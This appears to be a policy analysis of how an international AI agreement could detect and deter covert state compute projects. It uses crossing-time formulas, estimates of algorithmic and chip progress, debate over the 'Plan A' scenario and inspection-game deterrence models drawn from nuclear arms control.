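If a covert effort now needs ten times the smallest amount of hardware that verifiers can reliably detect, it could become undetectable in a year and a half or in more than a decade, depending mainly on how fast AI methods improve. An agreement could slow that improvement, but its supporters disagree about whether it should restrict the methods or the chips.

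### The crossing time

Better algorithms lower S, the smallest significant size, and more efficient chips raise D, the smallest detectable size, wherever verifiers look for power or heat. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year, and compute per watt rises by a factor of h. After t years:

S after t years = S ÷ a^t

D after t years = D × h^t

The two sizes are equal when (a × h)^t = S ÷ D, so the crossing time is:

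t = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(a × h)

Both examples here use assumed values of 100,000 H100e for S and 10,000 H100e for D. The value for D is optimistic, because satellites alone would probably miss a cluster several times that size. If a is 3 and h is 1.6, the crossing time is 2.30 ÷ 1.57, or about 1.5 years. If a is 1.2 and h is 1, it is 2.30 ÷ 0.18, or about 12.6 years.

A negative answer means S is already below D. This is true of the middle case of 16,600 H100e if the verifier has only satellites.

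Better detection adds little time when progress is fast. A verifier who learned to find clusters of 1,000 H100e instead of 10,000 would gain 1.5 more years at the fast rates but 12.6 at the slow ones.

Verifiers can also keep improving their methods. If they reduce D by a factor of v each year, the bottom of the formula becomes ln(a × h ÷ v), and the sizes never cross as long as v is at least a × h. The AI Futures Project counts on such improvement in its *Plan A* scenario, where lie detectors and new ways of checking AI work make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One of the scenario's authors gives such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance if the world pauses at AI as good as top human experts. An agreement that starts sooner, with weaker AI, would have to work without them.

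### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of *a* range from about 3 to 60, largely because they measure different things. Scher and colleagues cite a factor of 3 for the yearly fall in the operations needed to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI estimates about 6, with wide uncertainty. The highest figures, 16 to 60, describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing leading model falls. Followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's output, so the computation they need falls faster than it does for the leaders.

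The table gives the crossing time in years when S is ten times D.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | What the rate describes | No gain in chip efficiency (h = 1) | Efficiency grows (h = 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Assumed rate under a strict agreement | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | Past progress at small scale | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Training a model of given ability | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Epoch AI's higher estimate | 1.3 | 1.0 |
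| 16 | Catch-up progress, low estimate | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 60 | Catch-up progress, high estimate | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The catch-up rates can't last long under an agreement that stops leading models from advancing. They matter most in the first year or two, for a state that starts behind.

None of these rates measures how fast the hardware for a whole research effort shrinks. In the middle case, final training runs take only 9 percent of the hardware. Most experiments are also training runs, so each will need less hardware over time, but new ideas may require more experiments. Barnett found that the compute behind resource-intensive innovations doubled every year. S could therefore fall more slowly than the hardware needed to train a given model.

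### How fast chips improve

A value of 1.6 for h is plausible but not certain. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will get ten times the computing power from the same electricity after four years, or 1.8 times a year. Efficiency improved more slowly between H100s, which use 1.5 kilowatts each, and the chips at Colossus 2, which use 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. If the two generations are two to three years apart, the improvement was between 1.2 and 1.3 times a year.

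Faster chips also help an operator evade chip accounting. If a verifier can overlook 5,000 missing chips, the computing power it can overlook grows with the speed of each chip.

But a covert effort benefits only if it can get the new chips. An effort that hid its hardware before the agreement began and can't add to it has an h of 1, and its stock shrinks as chips fail. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, 60 percent of the chips would still work after ten years. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario believes most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year effort would need replacements halfway through.

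Controlling new chips is therefore most valuable when algorithms are already improving slowly. In the table, reducing h from 1.6 to 1 adds about seven months if a is 3 but nine years if a is 1.2.

### Progress without large experiments

The rates from 3 upward come from a period when companies could run ever larger experiments. An agreement that banned those experiments would slow progress, but nobody has measured by how much.

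The best available clue is the 1.5-fold yearly gain at small scale that Gundlach and others found. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion says that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a covert effort got only the remaining tenth (on a logarithmic scale) of a threefold yearly improvement, *a* would be about 1.1 and the crossing time would be 21 years.

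One of the scenario's authors imagines a less comfortable case. In a world that has dismantled its chip factories, a hidden project with 100,000 chips improves its algorithms by "an OOM or two" (10-fold to 100-fold) between 2030 and 2040. That is a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year, which gives a crossing time of five to ten years if h is 1. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, but its rate is close to the small-scale rate that Gundlach and others found.

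A reasonable planning range for a strict ban is therefore 1.2 to 1.6 a year. The range could be too low, because a hidden effort would search harder than companies have for methods that suit a fixed stock of chips. It also assumes that lawful research stops. If lawful laboratories keep improving their algorithms and the improvements leak, the covert effort gets them without running any experiments.

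### The ten-year claim

*Plan A* assumes that its agreement has about ten years before hidden hardware becomes a serious threat. According to Astral Codex Ten, a state would need that long to reach an intelligence explosion on the chips it had hidden. Untrackable hardware is a separate problem, which Scott Alexander expects within a few decades, once chips and algorithms have improved enough for academic-grade hardware to train a dangerous AI.

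The AI Futures Project has published the estimate on which the ten years largely depend. Thomas Larsen writes that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. In the earlier formula for research pace, this corresponds to a λ of 0.78, with a range from 0.54 to 0.90:

pace relative to the leader = (share of the leader's research hardware)^0.78

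A covert project with a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal would progress at about a fourteenth of their pace. The scenario's pause begins in early 2030, when superintelligence would otherwise be about a year away, so the covert project would take about 14 years and finish in 2044. With Larsen's interval, the time ranges from 6 to 22 years. A puzzled reader of the branch about the covert project also took it to imply superintelligence in about 2044, so this calculation is probably close to the group's own reasoning.

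The result depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. A project with a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute, instead of a thirtieth, would need only six years. The group's figures for hidden hardware also differ by a factor of three. It uses 500,000 H100e in the branch, but its median estimate of what China could divert is 1.5 million.

Leaks could shorten the time further, since lawful research is public in the scenario. The ten years therefore depend on regulators slowing the improvement of lawful algorithms, and one critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks regulators could at most halve the pace. Halving a threefold yearly improvement, again on a logarithmic scale, gives 1.7-fold a year, or about 240-fold over ten years. Work that needed 500,000 H100e at the start would then need about 2,000 at the end. If algorithms improved 1.2-fold a year, the ten-year improvement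 would be only about 6-fold, and the same work would still need about 80,000.

Alexander's figure of a few decades also depends on slow progress. Suppose a dangerous AI now takes a million H100e to train, and a cluster as small as 100 H100e is impossible to track. The hardware needed would have to shrink by a factor of 10,000, which takes about 6 years at the fast rates in the first example and 50 at the slow ones. For it to take 30 years, a × h has to stay below about 1.4. Astral Codex Ten suggests that cheap measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it might take either a general slowdown in economic growth or measures that look authoritarian.

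Ten years is a fair central estimate for an effort that starts with few chips and learns little from outside. But verifiers would be too optimistic to rely on ten years of safety, because the low end of Larsen's interval is only six years, even before allowing for leaks.

### Restraining algorithms or restraining compute

*Plan A* aims to slow algorithmic progress while letting monitored compute grow, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project. The AI Futures Project also hopes that compulsory publication will discourage companies from investing in algorithms, because rivals could copy the results. But a participant in the discussion reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

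The critic who thinks regulators could at most halve the pace would rather control hardware. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new set of training data. Outside academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter, but the standard tests don't show it, and by the time American regulators raise the matter, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Governments can find and count chips, factories and the machines that print chips much more easily than they can track a new training method. He proposes destroying many of these and expects that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

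A less drastic proposal in the same discussion would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve at whatever pace the remaining chips allow. Its proposer thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

One of the scenario's authors replied that scarcity makes hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little in *Plan A*, where lawful companies have vastly more, but it might gain a lot in a world that had stopped making them. The reply is convincing if the cheating state wants to overtake its rivals, but weaker if it only wants to reach a fixed level of capability.

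Growth also makes chip accounting harder. If the scenario's stock of 200 million H100e grew 100-fold to 20 billion, an error of just 0.01 percent would hide 2 million. Inspectors in the factories could keep errors among new chips very small, but their counts would have to be far more accurate than those of any existing system.

Some critics would also restrict what researchers may publish. One reader of the announcement wants Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, with the findings kept secret from everyone else. Another participant pointed out that if researchers discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it and each could run it in secret.

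### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson objected in July 2026 that *Plan A* would make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood stacked inside a city that is trying to keep out a fire. By his reading of the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He takes each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster:

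- **By 2033:** 5² = 25 times faster, so a year of progress takes about two weeks.
- **By 2040:** 5⁴ = 625 times faster, so a year of progress takes less than a day.

Forbidden methods would accumulate too. Companies would publish their new algorithms, and the governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

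If this objection is right, a covert effort could use a modest hidden cluster only to work out how to combine the forbidden methods, or how to deceive the monitors, and then build a superintelligence in a sudden dash on the state's declared hardware. A monitoring system that finds such a cluster within a year would give no protection against a two-week dash.

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts the most extreme speeds because some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips can run more experiments in parallel, but they can't make any of them finish sooner. This is a good reason to doubt that a year's progress could fit into a day. It is a weaker reason to doubt a rapid effort lasting a few months, which would still be too fast for most inspections.

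The scenario already addresses this problem, partly because Davidson raised it in comments on a draft. Its solution is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can quickly destroy the other's data centers. The United States would build nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this reversibility as one of the plan's four principles, meaning that if the deal breaks down, all the computing power added since it began is destroyed.

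Davidson sees three weaknesses in this answer. The victim would have to detect the breach quickly, destroy the chips quickly, and be willing to act. A delay of even a few days in detection or destruction could be too long, but he worries most about willingness. If the United States broke the agreement and China responded as planned, both would lose their data centers, chip factories and robots. Each country would keep a reserve of older chips in storage, but the American reserve would be much larger. China's computing power would therefore fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, which gives China a strong reason not to carry out the threat.

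Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories first and let software improve slowly. Davidson admits that software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects. He suggests better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any chips except those of the lawful projects. He also concedes that *Plan A* has an advantage, because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones whose reasoning people can't read.

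Davidson's alternative would shorten the crossing time. With S at ten times D and h at 1, the crossing time is 12.6 years if a is 1.2, but only 2.1 years if lawful software improves threefold a year and all of that improvement leaks. It is 5.7 years if covert efforts benefit only at the small-scale rate of 1.5. His alternative therefore depends heavily on whether governments can steer research towards methods that are useless to small clusters, which nobody has tried.

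*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* partly accepts the objection and counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project the day after the scenario came out, suggested working out a version that limits AI mainly by limiting compute, and said it would be easier to enforce than the project's own plan. He said most of the uncertainty about how much limiting compute would slow progress comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

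Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer either, but he would start by restraining hardware because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later if they came to distrust new software. If they instead let hardware grow and then came to distrust their monitoring, they would have to destroy data centers and factories their economies already depended on.

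## How likely must detection be to deter a violation?

A 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would lose four times as much if caught as it would gain if undetected. If the state could instead gain ten times what it might lose, the chance would have to be about 91 percent. The chance needed to deter covert AI research could fall between these figures or outside them, because governments disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth and how firmly rivals would respond.

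### The basic condition

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses L if its rivals catch it. Keeping to the agreement counts as zero. If p is the probability of detection, then:

expected result of cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control in general. If L is four times G, p must exceed 1/5, or 20 percent. If G is ten times L, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent.

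The relevant p is the probability of detecting the method of cheating that the state would choose. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator takes the route least likely to be detected, so a monitoring system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared data centers but only 15 percent of hidden clusters, p is 15 percent.

The condition also assumes that rivals always respond and that their response takes the gain away. Suppose instead that they respond with probability r, and otherwise the violator carries on undisturbed. Then:

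p × r > G ÷ (G + L)

If rivals always respond but detect the violation only after the violator has secured its gain, the violator keeps G but loses L, and the condition becomes p > G ÷ L.

| Response to detection | p needed if L is four times G | p needed if G is ten times L |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and in time | 20% | 91% |
| In time, but with a 50% chance of coming | 40% | No probability is enough |
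| In time, but with a 10% chance of coming | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |
| Certain, but too late to take away the gain | 25% | No probability is enough |

A state that expects a decisive advantage is therefore very hard to deter. It would expect G to be extremely high and L to be low, because rivals it could disarm could not punish it. If G is 100 times L, p has to exceed 99 percent to deter the state.

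Reducing G may then be more practical than raising p. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning an AI race. A violator gains less if its rivals can quickly resume their own research.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that states may also break a poorly verified agreement because they expect others to break it first. If a state would lose C by complying while its rival cheated, p must exceed (G + C) ÷ (G + L). With L at four times G and C equal to G, the required probability of detection doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

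### When the risk builds up over years

If a verifier has a 30 percent chance of finding a cluster each year, and the years are independent, its chance over three years is:

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

This helps only if the effort needs three years. A one-year effort faces a 30 percent risk of detection, and a six-month effort faces 16 percent. If L is four times G, the same monitoring deters the one-year effort but not the six-month one. If G is ten times L, deterrence requires a 91 percent risk, which takes almost seven years to build up. A covert effort could take anywhere from about a year, to improve an open model, to more than a decade, to produce an intelligence explosion on few chips.

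The risk of detection also builds up more slowly if a site stays hidden for the same reason every year. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the verifier's methods can't find the site at all, and otherwise a 60 percent chance of finding it each year. The first-year risk is still 30 percent, but the three-year risk is 47 percent, instead of the 66 percent it would be if each year carried an independent 30 percent risk.

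*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agreements with the formula:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here w is the number of months a secret advance needs to pay off, and m is the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose it. In the paper's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months. If m is 0.032, the chance of detection within those 12 months is 32 percent, and cheating is no better than cooperating. Monitoring would take about 31 months on average to expose the advance, far longer than the cheater needs.

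A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so deterrence protects a verifier only if the other government weighs the risks as it does in the model. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would require an m of 0.19, six times as high. *Agreements Have a Clock* also sets an upper limit on monitoring, because no country will accept inspections whose burden exceeds its gains from cooperation. If secret advances bring benefits quickly, the monitoring needed for deterrence may exceed that limit, and then no agreement can both deter cheating and attract members.

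### The nuclear agency's deadlines

*Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay in detection that still lets an agreement achieve its purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has put numbers on this idea. Its unit of material is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The detection goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

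| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

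When inspectors plan how many items to check, they aim for a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion where they want high assurance and 20 percent where low assurance is enough. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, reports that an advisory group proposed these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. He is puzzled that the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal. He considers that conversion time realistic because Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Even if inspectors met the goal, diplomats would have too little time to stop the state from finishing a weapon. He adds that limited money and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals call for.

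His objection applies equally to AI, because a verifier has to leave time for a response:

time available for detection = time until the violation pays off − time needed to respond

If a covert effort needs a year and governments need three months to act, the verifier has nine months to detect it. A system with a 30 percent chance of detecting the effort in a year has only a 23 percent chance of detecting it in nine months. For a 90 percent chance within nine months, the system would need a yearly chance of 95 percent.

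The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the quantities and conversion times but no longer lists the three fixed deadlines among its basic concepts. The agency now studies how each state could obtain material for a weapon and sets targets to match, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. This approach grew out of reforms in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in states the agency was already inspecting.

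Hidden facilities are the closest nuclear equivalent of a covert AI effort, and the IAEA seems to treat them differently from declared ones. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, says the agency's presentations suggest that it would set targets for how often staff analyze information and visit sites. These targets specify how much work inspectors do, not how likely they are to detect a violation. An AI agreement could set similar targets, but defining a significant quantity of chips would be difficult because better algorithms keep reducing the number needed.

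### Why inspectors randomize

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector and the party under inspection each choose the best response to the other. Avenhaus illustrates it with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, inspectors would be a waste of money, but if the inspectors stayed at home, passengers would stop paying. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so each does best by being unpredictable. Dodging the fare brings no benefit on average when:

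probability of a check = fare ÷ fine

For example, with a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors need to check 5 percent of trips to deter fare dodging. In practice, Munich's inspectors cost about twice as much as they collected in fines. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away.

Unpredictable timing matters for arms control too. In a second model, by Avenhaus and Canty, a thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation, and inspectors make one extra visit during the year. The longer a violation lasts before detection, the more the state gains. A state that sees the extra inspectors leave can start cheating at once and go undetected until the end of the year. The best date for the extra inspection is therefore the middle of the year, which still always lets the state cheat for six months.

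In this model, if inspections never make mistakes, the penalty must exceed half the gain from a full year of cheating to deter it. A penalty worth 37 percent of that gain is enough if the inspector chooses the date of the extra inspection at random and the state can't tell whether it has already happened. By this logic, a verifier should always hold back some of its yearly quota of challenge inspections, because if it used them all by June, the host could cheat for the rest of the year without risking another.

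### How false alarms weaken deterrence

False alarms make complying less attractive, because a state can suffer even if it obeys the rules. Let α be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a state that complies, and F the cost of the accusation to that state. Avenhaus's condition then becomes:

p > (G + α × F) ÷ (G + L)

Suppose L is four times G and F is twice G. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent then raises the required p from 20 to 22 percent, and a rate of 50 percent raises it to 40 percent.

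A harsher punishment can't make up for careless accusations. If a false accusation hurts an innocent state as much as a true one hurts a guilty state (F = L), the probability of detecting a violation, p, must be greater than the probability of a false accusation, α, however harsh the punishment is. Threatening to bomb data centers on weak evidence could therefore deter less than a milder threat based on good evidence.

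False alarms also tempt inspectors to stop inspecting. If a state never cheats, inspections produce nothing except occasional false accusations, which both sides want to avoid, according to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*. But if inspections stop, the state has a reason to cheat. The chapter's solution is for inspectors to commit publicly to continuing, strictly enough to make cheating unprofitable. An AI agreement could do this by guaranteeing inspectors' funding for many years, so that a long period without violations doesn't lead to budget cuts.

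### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have a similar model for computations that several parties carry out together without trusting one another. They had usually assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the procedure while trying to learn secrets or break it in any way it could. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, designed procedures for a party that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, define the "deterrence factor" as the minimum probability that honest parties will catch a cheater. They say procedures that rely on it are much more efficient than those that must withstand every possible attack.

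Designers of AI verification systems have adopted this model because a verifier needs to catch only one violation to damage a state's reputation. If devices at a declared data center recorded all computing jobs and inspectors checked a random 1 percent, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 forbidden jobs. The operator could still blame a suspicious record on a faulty device, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate anomalies.

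The model fits hidden clusters less well. A hidden cluster provides no records to sample, and its operator may run thousands of forbidden jobs without increasing the risk of detection. A state that expects to win before anyone can respond may also stop caring about its reputation, in which case it is no longer a covert adversary.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, according to an article in the defense and strategy publication War on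 the Rocks. Inspections also gave the visitors an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

An invented example shows why seismologists couldn't have settled the dispute. Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occur each year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 15 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 35 percent chance. If L is four times G, the required chance is 20 percent, so seven inspections deter cheating and three don't. If L is ten times G, the required chance is 9 percent and three are enough. If L equals G, the required chance is 50 percent and neither number is enough. Seismologists could estimate the number of suspicious tremors, but only governments could judge how much a secret test was worth to Moscow and how much Moscow feared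 exposure.

Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make the same kind of judgment about hidden clusters, but with less agreement about what a successful violation is worth. *War on the Rocks* argues that limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leader that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to let others monitor it.

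### What rivals could do after detection

L and r depend on how rivals would respond, which proposals for AI verification often leave open. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, say their analysis ends at detection and doesn't specify what response would deter violations. Supporters of strict limits have suggested responses ranging from sanctions to destroying the violator's AI infrastructure.

Governments can start with mild sanctions and tighten them without risking war. However, sanctions work slowly, and a one-year effort could finish before they hurt. A country that lost 2 percent of its output to sanctions each year for five years would lose a tenth of one year's output in total, which is little compared with a decisive military advantage. Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, so a major power might expect them to weaken over time. Cutting off chip supplies would be more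 effective because it would also reduce G, although a state with its own chip factories would suffer less. Sanctions are best suited to deterring smaller states that depend on imports.

Rivals could instead resume their own research, which would shrink the violator's lead. The United States and China could each make this threat credibly, because neither would want to stay paused while the other advanced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models defection as restarting the race, and concludes that an agreement would be more stable if verification kept the defector from building a large lead first.

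But resuming research brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, so a government might hesitate to do it over a cluster of a few thousand chips. A violator might count on that hesitation. The threat to resume would also fail to deter a state that preferred a race to the agreement, and few would believe that two great powers would restart a race to punish a small country.

The harshest proposal is to threaten the violator's data centers. AI Frontiers describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a framework by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. Unlike sanctions, sabotage can take away G quickly, so it could deter even a state that expects a decisive advantage.

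Its main weakness against a covert effort is that rivals have to know where the hardware is. An informant might reveal that a project exists without knowing its location, and striking one of ten sites would leave the other nine running. Copies of the model and the research results could survive even if all the chips were destroyed. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could also start a war, so that state might not believe the threat. The threat is more credible against a large, known site or a weaker country than against a small cluster hidden by a major power.

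*War on the Rocks* proposes that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. This would make a response more certain, which can matter more than making it more severe. With L at four times G, raising r from 50 to 100 percent halves the required chance of detection from 40 to 20 percent. Doubling L while r stays at 50 percent has about the same effect, reducing it to 22 percent. But if r is 10 percent, even certain detection would not deter a violation with L doubled.

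### Would fear of AI be enough?

Some participants in the debate over *Plan A* think monitoring matters less than this arithmetic suggests. They expect that if the United States and China feared advanced AI enough to accept such a strict agreement, neither would want to build it in secret.

Another participant replied that fear wouldn't remove the temptation, because the cheater gets the whole advantage in power while both countries share the danger. Suppose a secret advance is worth 10 to the state that makes it but creates a risk that harms each country by 6. The total harm of 12 exceeds the gain of 10, so both are right to ban it, yet the cheater still gains 4 overall. If both governments feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit and be tempted to exceed that one. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

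The reply is correct that we can't rely on fear alone, but fear still makes deterrence easier. In the example, fear reduces G from 10 to 4, which lowers the required chance of detection from 50 to 29 percent if L is 10. Rivals who are afraid are also more likely to respond.

Fear of superintelligence would do much less to deter a state that wanted only a narrow capability. An AI that breaks into military networks may frighten other countries without seeming dangerous to the government that owns it. Even a government that fears superintelligence may trust its own engineers to stop in time, and a new leader may not share the fear.
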